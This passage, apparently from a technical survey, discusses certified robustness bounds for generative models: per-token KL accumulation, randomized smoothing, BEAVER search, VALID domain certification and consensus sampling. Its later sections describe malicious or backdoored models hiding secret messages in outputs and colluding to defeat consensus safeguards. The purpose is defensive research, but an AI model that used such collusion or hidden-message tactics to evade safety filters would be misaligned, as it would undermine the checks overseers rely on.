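| 0.01 | −32.4 | −36.1 | −92.7 | −111.6 |
| 0.1 | −43.4 | −54.5 | −138.6 | −296.5 |

Condessa and Kolter also attacked ten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.1. The ordinary model's score dropped from −28.3 to −114.0, while the score of the model trained to withstand changes of that size dropped only from −41.3 to −50.1. But robust training made the generated digits less sharp and turned the CIFAR-10 samples into blurs.

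The certificate covers the score of the altered picture, not the shift in what the model generates. Because the score includes reconstruction error, a high score keeps reconstructions fairly close to the altered picture, but it doesn't limit how far their distribution has moved. The encoder intervals could provide such a limit through the KL argument above, with the extra term for the variance, but Condessa and Kolter did not calculate it. The attack doesn't apply when the model generates new pictures, because it then uses no input picture.

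### Random numbers as inputs

Interval methods can also treat a generator's random seed as one more input. The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes such a test (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A generator draws the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four random numbers, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays near the requested distance whenever all five numbers lie in small ranges. Of 21 such problems, the best tools proved the property in 8 and found a real counterexample in 12.

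If such a proof shows that the property holds for every permitted input and every seed in a box, and a random seed falls in the box with probability π, then the property holds with probability at least π for each permitted input. But if each of the box's four ranges contains a tenth of the possible values, π is only 0.0001. Covering all seeds would then take 10,000 such boxes, or 10⁵⁰ with 50 random numbers.

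Treating random numbers as if an attacker chose them also gives loose bounds on averages. Suppose a model flips 100 fair coins and adds 0.01 to a danger score for each head. The interval is 0 to 1, although the average score is exactly 0.5.

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, handle randomness directly. They define a probabilistic specification as the requirement that

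ψ(φ(p₀)) ≤ 0 for every p₀ in a permitted set

where p₀ is a distribution of inputs, φ is the network, which turns p₀ into a distribution of outputs, and ψ is any number computed from that output distribution. To keep overdoses below 1%, for example, ψ would be the probability of an overdose minus 0.01. A perturbation budget fits this definition too, with each p₀ putting all its probability on one permitted photograph.

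To bound an average score, the method uses a function at each layer to forecast that average from the layer's values. The bound is the highest average forecast that any permitted input can produce at the first layer, plus the largest amount by which the forecast can rise on average at each later step. Any choice of forecasts gives a valid bound. Perfect forecasts would make the bound exact because they never rise on average, but they are too hard to compute. Berrada and colleagues mostly use linear functions.

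The experiments used classifiers whose weights are random or that switch off random neurons on each run. For one classifier with 512 neurons, the method guaranteed the correct digit on 74.6% of pictures under pixel changes of up to 0.025, compared with 60.2% for an earlier bound. The experiments also certified how well a network's confidence separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 50% is chance. With pixel changes of up to 0.001, the guaranteed score for the largest network was 29.5%, compared with 0% for the older method, while an actual attack lowered the score to 67.4%. The new guarantee is a large improvement, but because it is below 50%, it doesn't rule out a detector that does worse than chance.

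The method does not yet suit text generators. It assumes that each layer applies a random linear map followed by a simple function, and that all random quantities are bounded. The number of steps it needs to treat the softmax exactly is proportional to 3^d, where d is the number of labels. This factor is 59,049 for ten labels and about 10^47,712 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

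The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with case splitting, won the competition in 2026. It also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. Its 2026 results on four tests show what makes a network hard to verify:

| Network | Parameters | Permitted changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
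| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | A box in a 30-number summary of the sentence | 418 proved and 662 refuted, of 1,080 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | All pixels of a thumbnail, by 1/255 | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Image generator for driving scenes | 500,000–68 million | Five numbers, in small ranges | 8 proved and 12 refuted, of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 proved, of 18 |

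The number of parameters is not the only obstacle. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but it consists of convolutions, ReLU and other simple steps. The transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers kept them shallow and narrow because full-sized ones would be too hard to verify. The problems exclude pictures that were easy to verify or that an attack could break, so 123 of 200 is not a success rate for ordinary pictures.

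A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that result is doubtful. The test contains almost no pictures with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that reported every problem as proved would also score 200. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other tests. Seven other tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one such answer.

The sentence classifier is much simpler than a language model. A separate language model computes the 30-number summary, and the proof doesn't cover that step. The box encloses the summaries of a sample of rewordings, so the summary of a new rewording may fall outside it.

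Llama-3-8B, the smaller of the two models behind the safety detectors of Chen and colleagues, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the competition's transformers. Researchers can check larger language models in pieces. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies bounds on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, one block at a time, with a median time of about 1.4 minutes per block and text sample. Bounds on separate blocks do not give a bound on the model's output, because the uncertainty leaving one block has to pass through all the later ones.

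### Why transformers are hard

Attention multiplies two uncertain quantities together. Suppose an attention score adds up 64 products of two numbers, each equal to 1 give or take 0.1. Every product lies between 0.81 and 1.21, so after the usual division by 8, the score lies between 6.48 and 9.68. If two tokens both have such scores, they start with equal weight, but interval bounds allow one of them to end up with 96% of their combined weight. A linear relaxation does better because it keeps the main part of each product and loses only the product of the two uncertainties, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This loss grows with the square of the uncertainty.

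Separate intervals also lose the constraint that the softmax weights add up to 1. In the three-token table, for instance, the probability ranges allow totals from 0.83 to 1.17, and the next layer's bounds must also cover these impossible combinations. The usual rescaling step loosens the bounds further because its divisor is uncertain too. The competition's transformers avoid this by using batch normalization, whose divisor is fixed after training.

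These losses accumulate with depth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested a small four-layer transformer with input changes of up to 0.005. When the method passed its bounds through one layer after another, it certified 12.5% of the queries about the third layer and none about the fourth. An alternative that approximates all the earlier layers in one step restored the certificates, but they depend on an approximation error estimated from 30 sampled points rather than a proved limit.

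Developers can also train networks to keep their bounds tight, as Condessa and Kolter did, but the competition's image classifiers show that this training lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly and had certificates for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with this training, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 6.6% of the pictures within 1,000 seconds each at 2/255, and 14.3% for a wider version of the network.

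## How do per-token bounds add up over a long answer?

Lipschitz and interval methods bound the logits for a single token, but a reply to the parent may have hundreds of tokens. Each token the model draws becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early change can affect everything after it. If the altered photograph makes the reply open with "Children" instead of "Give", the model then completes a different sentence.

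In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out that a certificate for one position assumes all earlier tokens are unchanged. If an attacker can change any of them, the certificate is unsound.

The remedy is to compare the two photographs at the same prefix (the text written so far) and to prove a limit that holds for every prefix. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 500th token has 10²⁴⁹⁵ possible prefixes. A Lipschitz constant for the whole network covers all of them, whereas an interval calculation covers only the prefix it was run on.

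### Adding up total variation

Suppose that at every prefix, the next-token distributions for the two photographs are within a total variation distance t of each other. We can draw the two replies jointly, one token at a time. While they are still identical, both continue from the same prefix, so we can make their next tokens match with probability at least 1 − t. All T tokens then match with probability at least (1 − t)^T, and therefore

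TV of the replies ≤ 1 − (1 − t)^T

For t = 0.001 and T = 500, the limit is 0.39. *SimpleMark* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for hiding messages in generated text, proves the same formula for tokens drawn independently.

No tighter bound follows from t alone. Suppose that, at each position, the altered photograph adds a 0.1% chance of a token that never appears with the original. The probability that a 500-token reply lacks that token then falls from 1 to 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so the shift is about 0.39.

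The same t can also be nearly harmless. If every token is a coin flip and the attack changes the odds from 50:50 to 50.1:49.9, t is again 0.001. Over 500 flips, this bias is hard to notice amid the random variation, and the total variation distance between the two reply distributions is only about 0.018.

### Adding up KL divergence

KL divergence distinguishes these two cases. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio for the reply is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Averaging over replies gives the chain rule:

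KL of the replies = Σ over positions of (the next token's KL, averaged over prefixes)

If the KL divergence between the next-token distributions is at most κ at every prefix, the KL divergence over an answer of T tokens is at most T·κ. For the coin flips, κ is 0.000002 and the total is 0.001, which by Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to 0.022. For the token that was impossible before the perturbation, the KL divergence of the "after" distribution relative to the "before" distribution is infinite.

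*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) names the chain rule as the main reason people compare language models by KL divergence. Total variation has no such rule.

### A reply of 500 tokens

Suppose that no permitted change to the photograph moves any logit by more than η = 0.01, whatever the prefix. As shown earlier, the max-divergence for one token is then at most 2η = 0.02. A short proof also shows that the KL divergence for one token is at most η²/2 = 0.00005.

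Let Q be the original next-token distribution and m(x) the amount by which the logit of token x moves. The new distribution P is proportional to Q(x)·e^(m(x)), so

KL(Q‖P) = ln(average of e^m) − average of m

with both averages taken under Q. Imagine making the change gradually, with s running from 0 to 1, and let K(s) = ln(average of e^(s·m)). K starts at 0 with a slope equal to the average of m, so the KL divergence is the height of the curve above its starting tangent at s = 1. The curvature of K at s is the variance of m under the partly changed distribution. Numbers between −η and η have a variance of at most η², so the curve can rise at most η²/2 above the tangent. The same limit holds for KL(P‖Q), because undoing the change also moves each logit by at most η.

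The curvature argument also limits the Rényi divergence of order α to αη²/2 per token, and this too adds up over the reply. The totals differ enormously in what they guarantee:

| Measure | Limit per token | Limit for 500 tokens | Most harmful replies per 10,000, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, by joint drawing | 0.005 | 0.92 | 9,185 |
| Max-divergence | 0.02 | 10 (a factor of 22,000) | No useful limit |
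| KL divergence | 0.00005 | 0.025 (TV at most 0.11) | 75 |
| Rényi divergence, order 19 | 0.00095 | 0.475 | 2.5 |

The factor of 22,000 is possible only if all 500 tokens in a reply become more likely by the largest possible factor. In most replies, increases and decreases largely cancel. The log-ratio for the whole reply has a standard deviation of at most 0.22. Neither max-divergence nor the total variation rule accounts for this cancellation.

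It is best to add up KL or Rényi divergence across tokens and convert only the total to total variation. Converting the KL limit at every token gives a bound of 0.005 per token and 0.92 for the reply, while converting once at the end gives 0.11 for the reply. The 0.11 bound is close to the best possible, because a model that makes an even two-way choice at each token can shift by 0.089 under the same KL limit.

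The converted limit is η√T/2, which becomes vacuous at 4/η² tokens: 40,000 tokens for η = 0.01, 400 for η = 0.1 and four for η = 1. None of the methods described so far comes close to proving η = 0.01 for a large language model.

As with a single token, the KL bound requires the program to sample from the whole vocabulary. Suppose it keeps only the 20 most likely tokens, and a tiny change to the photograph swaps the 20th and 21st, each with a probability of about 0.002. KL is then infinite, so only the total variation rule applies. If such a swap can happen at every position, that rule limits the total variation over 500 tokens to 0.63.

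The chain rule doesn't require a limit for every prefix. KL(before‖after) averages over prefixes generated from the original photograph, which don't depend on the attack. A verifier could therefore sample replies to the original, compute an interval bound at each of their prefixes and average the results, with an allowance for sampling error. But this direction is less useful for rare harms. A total of 0.025 would let the probability of a harm rise from 1 in 10,000 to 253 in 10,000, compared with 75 in 10,000 for the same total in KL(after‖before).

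For a single altered photograph, anyone with access to the model's probabilities can check how much of the limit is real. Price and colleagues use the identity

TV = average over original replies of max(0, 1 − P(reply)/Q(reply))

where Q(reply) and P(reply) are its probabilities before and after the change. With 738 sampled replies, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence. It needs no embedding, but it covers only the alteration tested.

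### Adding noise once

Randomized smoothing avoids this accumulation if the whole reply depends on a single noisy copy of the photograph. Its limits for ε = σ (0.38 for total variation and 0.5 for KL) then hold for a reply of any length.

If an attack of size σ moved no logit by more than 0.01, adding up per-token bounds would give a lower KL limit than adding noise to the photograph for replies of up to 10,000 tokens, and it wouldn't hide any detail in the photograph. For longer replies, adding noise once would give the lower limit.

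### Voting on every token

Ghitu and Wicker study attackers who tamper with training data, and they handle the dependence between tokens without summing per-token bounds. They split the training data into separate parts and train one model on each. The models vote on each token, and they all continue from the same text with the winning token added.

Changing one training example can affect only one model, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two votes. A lead of at least 2k + 1 is therefore safe against k changed examples. If the lead is this large at the first position, the first token stays the same, so the models vote on the second token from the same prefix, and the same reasoning applies at each later position. The same k models are corrupted throughout, so the number of changes certified for the whole text is the minimum over its positions. Only the prefixes of the text produced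 need to be checked, because an attack within this limit cannot change the text.

The minimum shrinks as the text grows. In tests with 20 models trained on human preferences between chatbot replies, an average of about six tokens were guaranteed to stay identical after one example changed, or eight with an extra run-off vote. With nine changed examples and no run-off, the average was half a token or less.

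The method did much better on the narrower task of choosing and filling in calls to software tools. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 models on 50,000 examples. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to produce a different valid call. The combined system picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. Running the 500 models one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, instead of 0.3.

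To save time, each model can write a short phrase by itself before the vote. Phrases of five tokens gave similar guarantees, but with longer phrases the votes split among different wordings.

These certificates do not cover changes to the input, but the method could carry over to them. Ghitu and Wicker describe an earlier defence for systems that look up documents. It runs the model on each document separately, combines the next-token probabilities and outputs a token only if it leads the runner-up by a large enough margin. An attacker who controls a few documents can therefore influence only a few of the predictions being combined.

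A photograph cannot be divided in this way when the attacker may change every pixel. Each vote could instead come from a separate noisy copy of the photograph, with Cohen's radius protecting the winning token at each position. The radius for the whole reply would be the smallest of these, found where the vote is closest. If the winning token there gets only 55% of the votes, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.06. With 10,000 copies per token, a reply of 500 tokens would take five million model runs. The chances of error at each position also add up, so keeping the chance of a false certificate below 0.1% for the whole reply would require an error rate of 0.0002% per token.

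### Searching the tree of replies

If the question is only whether a reply breaks a rule, a program can search the possible replies directly. The method of Nazeri and colleagues, described earlier, gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both lower and upper bounds.

The program repeatedly takes the most probable text it has not yet processed. If the text is unfinished, one run of the model gives the probability of each one-token continuation. If it is finished, an oracle checks whether it obeys the rule. The probability of an acceptable reply is at least the total probability of the replies that passed, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those that failed.

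In a worked example, a model writes a command to list files and must not use commands that delete them. After eight model runs, the search has found acceptable commands with a total probability of 0.58 and a forbidden one with probability 0.09. The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order resolves every text above a given probability in fewer runs.

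They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, with replies capped at 16 or 32 tokens. For Llama-3.3-70B, they proved that 279 of the 300 prompts in a toxicity test had more than a 10% chance of a toxic reply. The search took an average of 511 model runs per prompt. With a version based on random sampling, they proved this for 34 prompts, using 2,328 runs each.

This comparison makes sampling look worse than it is, because the sampling version also had to reach certainty by adding up exact probabilities. If 10 of 20 sampled replies are toxic, a Clopper–Pearson interval already puts the probability of a toxic reply above 27% with 95% confidence.

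On code completion, 40% to 54% of prompts remained undecided, depending on the model. Longer replies are much harder. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 32-token reply has a probability of 0.03, and a particular 500-token reply about 10⁻²³. The search would have to visit an enormous number of such 500-token replies to account for much of the total probability.

The search also covers only one given prompt, not all its permitted alterations. Wadhwa and colleagues extend it to a random sample of prompts. In their email-leak test, at least 42% of the hostile contexts were risky for each of the five models, with 95% confidence. This shows how common risky prompts are, but not what the worst one can do.

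Combining the search with a per-token bound would cover every permitted change to the photograph. Suppose replies are at most 32 tokens long and the search proves that at most 5% of replies to the original photograph are harmful. If no permitted change moves any logit by more than 0.01, the total variation distance between the reply distributions for the original and changed photographs is at most 0.028, so at most 7.8% of replies to the changed photograph are harmful.

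### Conversations and agents

The chain rule can extend to a whole conversation. If two conversations have been identical so far, the parent's next question and the result of any web search have the same distribution in both, so only the model's own tokens add to the KL divergence. With η = 0.01, ten replies of 500 tokens give a KL limit of 0.25 and a total variation limit of 0.35. Hidden reasoning tokens also count, and 10,000 of them would raise the KL limit by 0.5.

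A model's reasoning can change the risk of its final answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1 for each of ten coding prompts. For nine of the prompts, the answer was provably risky after some chains and provably safe after others.

The chain rule requires the logit limit to hold for every possible history, including anything a tool might return. Suppose a change to a few pixels makes the assistant misread the medicine's name and look up the wrong leaflet, so that its input now differs from the original by thousands of words. The accumulated bound still covers this case because it already includes the probability that the search terms differ. A separate certificate for the next reply doesn't cover it if the certificate's perturbation budget allows only a few changed tokens.

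Ghitu and Wicker also offer a certificate for conversations, but it assumes the prompts are fixed. It also assumes that the attacker has a single budget of changed training examples and must keep up the harmful behaviour over several turns, which is harder than succeeding once. With nine changed examples, requiring success over several turns raised the average length over which they could rule out a specific harmful reply from about 9 tokens to about 22. This requirement doesn't help when one bad answer is enough to cause harm, as when a parent acts on the first one.

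An attacker may also act again during the conversation. If the parent sends ten photographs and the attacker changes each by ε = σ, the total variation limit under smoothing rises from 0.38 for one photograph to 0.89 for all ten. The agent might also open a web page that the attacker wrote from scratch, which a budget of d changed tokens cannot describe.

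## Can outputs be kept close to a fixed reference whatever the input?

Another kind of guarantee drops the perturbation budget and covers all possible prompts, including those an attacker writes from scratch. It uses a fixed reference G, a model that never receives the prompt, and requires that for every prompt x and every reply y

M(y | x) ≤ c · G(y)

where M(y | x) is the probability that the system answers x with y, and c is a multiplier. The right-hand side does not contain x, so nothing the attacker writes can change it.

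### Generate, score, reject

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, present a system of this kind called VALID. It is meant for chatbots that should stay on one topic, such as a health service's chatbot that should never explain tax fraud. VALID combines a large language model L with a small guide model G that has learned only from texts on the permitted topic:

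1. L writes a reply y of N tokens to the prompt x.
2. The program computes the reply's probability under L, given the prompt, and under G, without the prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) is at most kN, the system returns the reply. The developer chooses k.
4. Otherwise L writes a new reply. After T rejections, the system abstains.

The threshold grows with N because the ratio of a reply's probability under L to its probability under the guide G tends to grow with length, even for good replies. Suppose L gives each token of an on-topic reply twice the probability that G gives it, and each token of an off-topic reply ten times. The ratio for a 20-token on-topic reply is 2²⁰, or about a million. For a five-token off-topic reply it is only 100,000, so a fixed threshold that accepts the first would also accept the second. A threshold that allows a factor of four per token (k = 2) accepts the on-topic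 replies and rejects the off-topic ones at any length.

The proof of the guarantee is short. If the rule rejects y, the system never returns it. If the rule accepts y, then L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y), because that is the condition for accepting it. The probability of returning y on any one try is therefore at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and over T tries

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

For a 20-token reply with k = 3 and T = 1, the multiplier is 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸. The bound then depends on how probable the guide finds the text:

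| Guide's average probability per token | G(y) | Bound for any prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 12,000 (vacuous) |
| 0.05 | 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻²² |

(The averages are geometric.) Allowing five tries instead of one makes each bound five times as large.

A prompt such as "Repeat after me", followed by the forbidden text, makes L almost certain to write that text, so the ratio is huge and the system rejects the text. To get it accepted, the attacker has to find a prompt that makes L less likely to write it. In the middle row of the table, the best possible prompt succeeds about once in 100 million tries.

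### Plays, news and medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three topics, training each guide from scratch:

| Permitted topic | Large model | Guide's parameters | Off-topic test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 34 million | Film reviews, an old Bible and others |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109 million | The same, plus news on other subjects |
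| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

When k was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic texts for each topic had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

The remaining texts matter too, since an attacker can aim for whichever text has the highest bound. On the medical task, getting the bound for every off-topic test answer below 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of on-topic answers when only one try was allowed. Allowing five tries roughly halved the rate of wrong rejections at most settings of k. Emde and colleagues had removed answers shorter than ten tokens and those that could also have answered a medical question, so the test left out some of the hardest cases.

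They also measured how much VALID lowers scores on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. A question counted as correctly answered only if Llama chose the right option and VALID accepted the full written answer. The score was 73.4% without VALID, 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

The results were much worse on medical and biological questions from MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark. The score was 37.1% with a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. The guide, trained on PubMedQA, gave many correct exam answers such low probabilities that VALID rejected them.

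### A single text and a whole category

Each of these bounds applies to one exact text. A forbidden category contains an enormous number of texts, and their probabilities add up. If an explanation of tax fraud has 40 places where either of two words would do, there are about 10¹² versions of it. A bound of 10⁻¹⁰ on each version bounds their total probability by about 100, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

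Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every off-topic text or even define the category precisely, so they report the highest bound among a finite set of such texts. Anyone can compute the bound for another text, but it may exceed the reported maximum.

The maximum is easy to misread because it limits the probability of each text in the off-topic set, not the probability of the set as a whole. Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one reply from the off-topic set per year. They recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹. That is enough for any single text, but if the set contains 10,000 texts, the bound allows about 3,000 such replies a year.

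If the multiplier were a fixed number c, one could bound the probability of a whole category U without listing its texts. Summing the inequality over U gives M(U | x) ≤ c · G(U), so one would only need to know how often the guide produces anything in the category. VALID's multiplier is too large for this to be practical. If the guide writes a forbidden 20-token reply once in a billion attempts, multiplying by 10¹⁸ gives an upper bound of a billion, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

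### A guide that never sees the question

The probability the guide gives a reply doesn't depend on the question, so it can't show whether the reply fits. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." The guide gives this reply the same probability whether the question is "How often is a tax report due?", where it is a good answer, or "How often should I shower?", where it is a terrible one. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its reply.

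Because the guide lacks context, VALID can also reject useful replies, and the risk grows the more a reply depends on the prompt. Suppose the photograph of the medicine bottle shows a rare drug name. L can read it and gives the name a probability of 0.9, while the guide gives it one in a million. The name alone adds 20 to the log-ratio, and with k = 3 the limit for a 20-token reply is 60. A correct reply that mentions three such names is likely to fail.

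A very confident model has the same difficulty with ordinary words. If L is almost certain of its reply, VALID accepts the reply only if the guide gives its tokens an average probability of at least 1/8. Trying again helps little, because L will probably write the same reply.

Even a guide that recognises the topic perfectly would not make the replies correct. "Give 5 ml" and "Give 50 ml" are both medical advice, and a small guide may assign them similar probabilities. Emde and colleagues say that VALID probably cannot align a model, because the guide often can't distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings.

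### Two prompts with no replies in common

A cap relative to a fixed reference does not generally limit how far the output distribution shifts when the input changes. Suppose the reference gives each of four replies a probability of 0.25, and the multiplier c is 2:

| Reply | Reference | Original photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give 5 ml" | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Give one teaspoon" | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
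| "Give 50 ml" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Give ten teaspoons" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

For both photographs, no reply has more than twice its reference probability, so the cap holds. But the alteration turns every correct dose into a tenfold overdose, so the two output distributions have no replies in common and the total variation distance between them is 1.

If the system never abstains, a multiplier c below 2 limits the shift in total variation distance to at most c − 1. This is because the distance equals the sum, over all replies, of the larger of each reply's probabilities under the two inputs, minus 1, and that sum is at most c. Guaranteeing a limit of 0.05 this way requires c to be at most 1.05. The system would then give nearly the same distribution of replies to every question, including questions about different medicines.

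A fixed cap does limit how often unwanted outputs occur. If the reference produces some kind of harm once in a million replies and c is 100, no prompt can raise the rate above one in 10,000. This is a max-divergence bound relative to the reference. It limits only increases in probability, so an attacker may still be able to make useful replies disappear or force the system to abstain.

### A criterion for copyright

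VALID adapts an idea that Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed for a different purpose. They wanted to limit how often a model reproduces a protected work from its training data. For each work C, they compare the model with a "safe" model that never had access to C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, work C and output y,

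p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

Here k does not depend on the length of the output, so the bound also holds for whole categories, such as all texts substantially similar to C. But the safe model sees the prompt, so if a user pastes in a protected poem and asks for a copy, the safe model will also produce it, and the criterion allows this. Vyas and colleagues consider that reasonable, since a word processor doesn't infringe copyright when someone pastes a poem into it. VALID removes the prompt from the reference, so no prompt can raise its upper bound.

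To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train one model on each half. The combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, they sum to 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models, so the combined model makes no output more than 1/(1 − TV) times as likely as either of the two models does.

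For example, suppose the two models each output a different memorised poem half of the time and otherwise behave identically. The total variation distance between them is 0.5, so the multiplier is at most 2. The combined model never outputs either poem, because neither model ever outputs the other's poem.

Rescaling is impractical for long outputs, so they also propose rejecting samples whose probability is too far above their probability under the safe models. In one test, they trained an image generator on thumbnail images plus many copies of two additional images. With a threshold of k = 500, the method rejected 3.5% of the generator's images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. VALID uses the same rejection step but stops after T tries.

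The proved multiplier in that test was about 2⁵⁰¹. This bound may still be meaningful for exact copies, because Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model without access to a particular picture would produce it with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. Judging the bound for pictures that are merely similar would require knowing how likely the safe model is to produce any of them.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can be *near access-free* and still enable verbatim copying. The near access-free guarantee doesn't cover a series of prompts, or a single prompt based on a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

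### Agreement among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the approach to cases where some of the models may be malicious. They are concerned with harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. Their method uses n models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which:

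1. Pick a model at random and have it generate an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the n models gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all n.
4. If R rounds pass without an acceptance, abstain.

In each round, the probability of returning y is exactly the average of its s smallest values. This can't exceed its average probability under the safe models. Adding up over R rounds and over all outputs in a category U gives

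probability of U ≤ R · (average probability of U under the safe models)

Suppose two safe models recommend an overdose with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.0003, and a malicious third model does so with probability 0.9. With s = 2 and R = 5, the system recommends an overdose with probability at most 0.001, which is R times the two safe models' average of 0.0002. R does not grow with the length of the reply, so the bound covers every possible wording without requiring a list of them.

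However, the safe models also see the prompt, so they have to stay safe when given it. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than n − s models, while a jailbreak often works on many models.

The assumption about s is also essential. If an attacker controls two of the three models and both give the same overdose reply a probability of 0.9, the average of the two smallest probabilities is 0.45, so the system returns that reply in 45% of first rounds.

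### When the models rarely agree

The system abstains less often when the models' output distributions overlap more. Let Z be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to each output. The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Define the overlap between two models as one minus their total variation distance. With three models, two of them safe, Z is at least half the overlap between the safe ones. If that overlap is 0.2, the system abstains at most 59% of the time with R = 5 and at most 12% with R = 20, but raising R from 5 to 20 also makes the limit on harm four times as high.

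The overlap can be tiny for long texts. If two safe models overlap by 95% at every token, their overlap over 100 tokens may be as low as 0.6%. The system could then need about 230 rounds to answer half the time, and the limit on harm would be 230 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for short, tightly specified answers. They also suggest steering different models towards the outputs of one small, trusted model.

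The test used pictures generated by Janus-Pro-7B. One of the three sources hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, the system never returned a picture with a hidden number, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, more than independently trained models would.

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) try to eliminate abstention in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*. If all R rounds fail, their method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, returns one of the rejected outputs. It shortlists up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities and scores each by summing the n − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it. It then returns the candidate with the highest score.

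This adds a term to the bound on harm:

R · (average harm under the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

where ρ is the probability that the final choice is harmful. Cui and colleagues call the second term negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is the abstention rate of ordinary consensus sampling, which averaged 72% in their own tests with mostly safe models. The added term is negligible only if the original method would rarely have abstained.

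Their tests used simulated unsafe models and recorded which kind of model had generated each answer:

| Setting | Method | Safe model | Unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe models | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Mostly safe models | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

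Cui and colleagues describe the third row as a catastrophic loss of safety. Colluding models can make the original method reject most safe replies by giving them very low probabilities, but this mainly makes the system less useful. The original bound still holds if at least s models are safe, because the safe models' probabilities limit how often the method accepts an unsafe model's output. The reliable version returns far more answers from safe models, but in both settings it also returns about twice as many from unsafe ones.

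The final choice can also favour an attacker. Suppose two safe models word their long replies so differently that each reply is extremely improbable, while a malicious third model gives one overdose reply a probability of 0.9. If that reply reaches the shortlist, it has by far the highest total, so the system returns it, whereas the original method would have abstained.

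## How much computation does certification take, and how tight are the results?

When a model replies in free-form text, even someone with a large computing budget can't skip the proofs and measure the shift directly. They would have to compare how often each reply occurs for the original and the changed photograph, which takes far more replies than anyone could collect.

### Why measuring the shift doesn't work

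Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, work out how many samples it takes to tell whether two unknown distributions over n outcomes are identical or at least ε apart, where ε is twice the total variation distance. Up to a constant factor, the answer is

max(n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), n^(1/2)/ε²)

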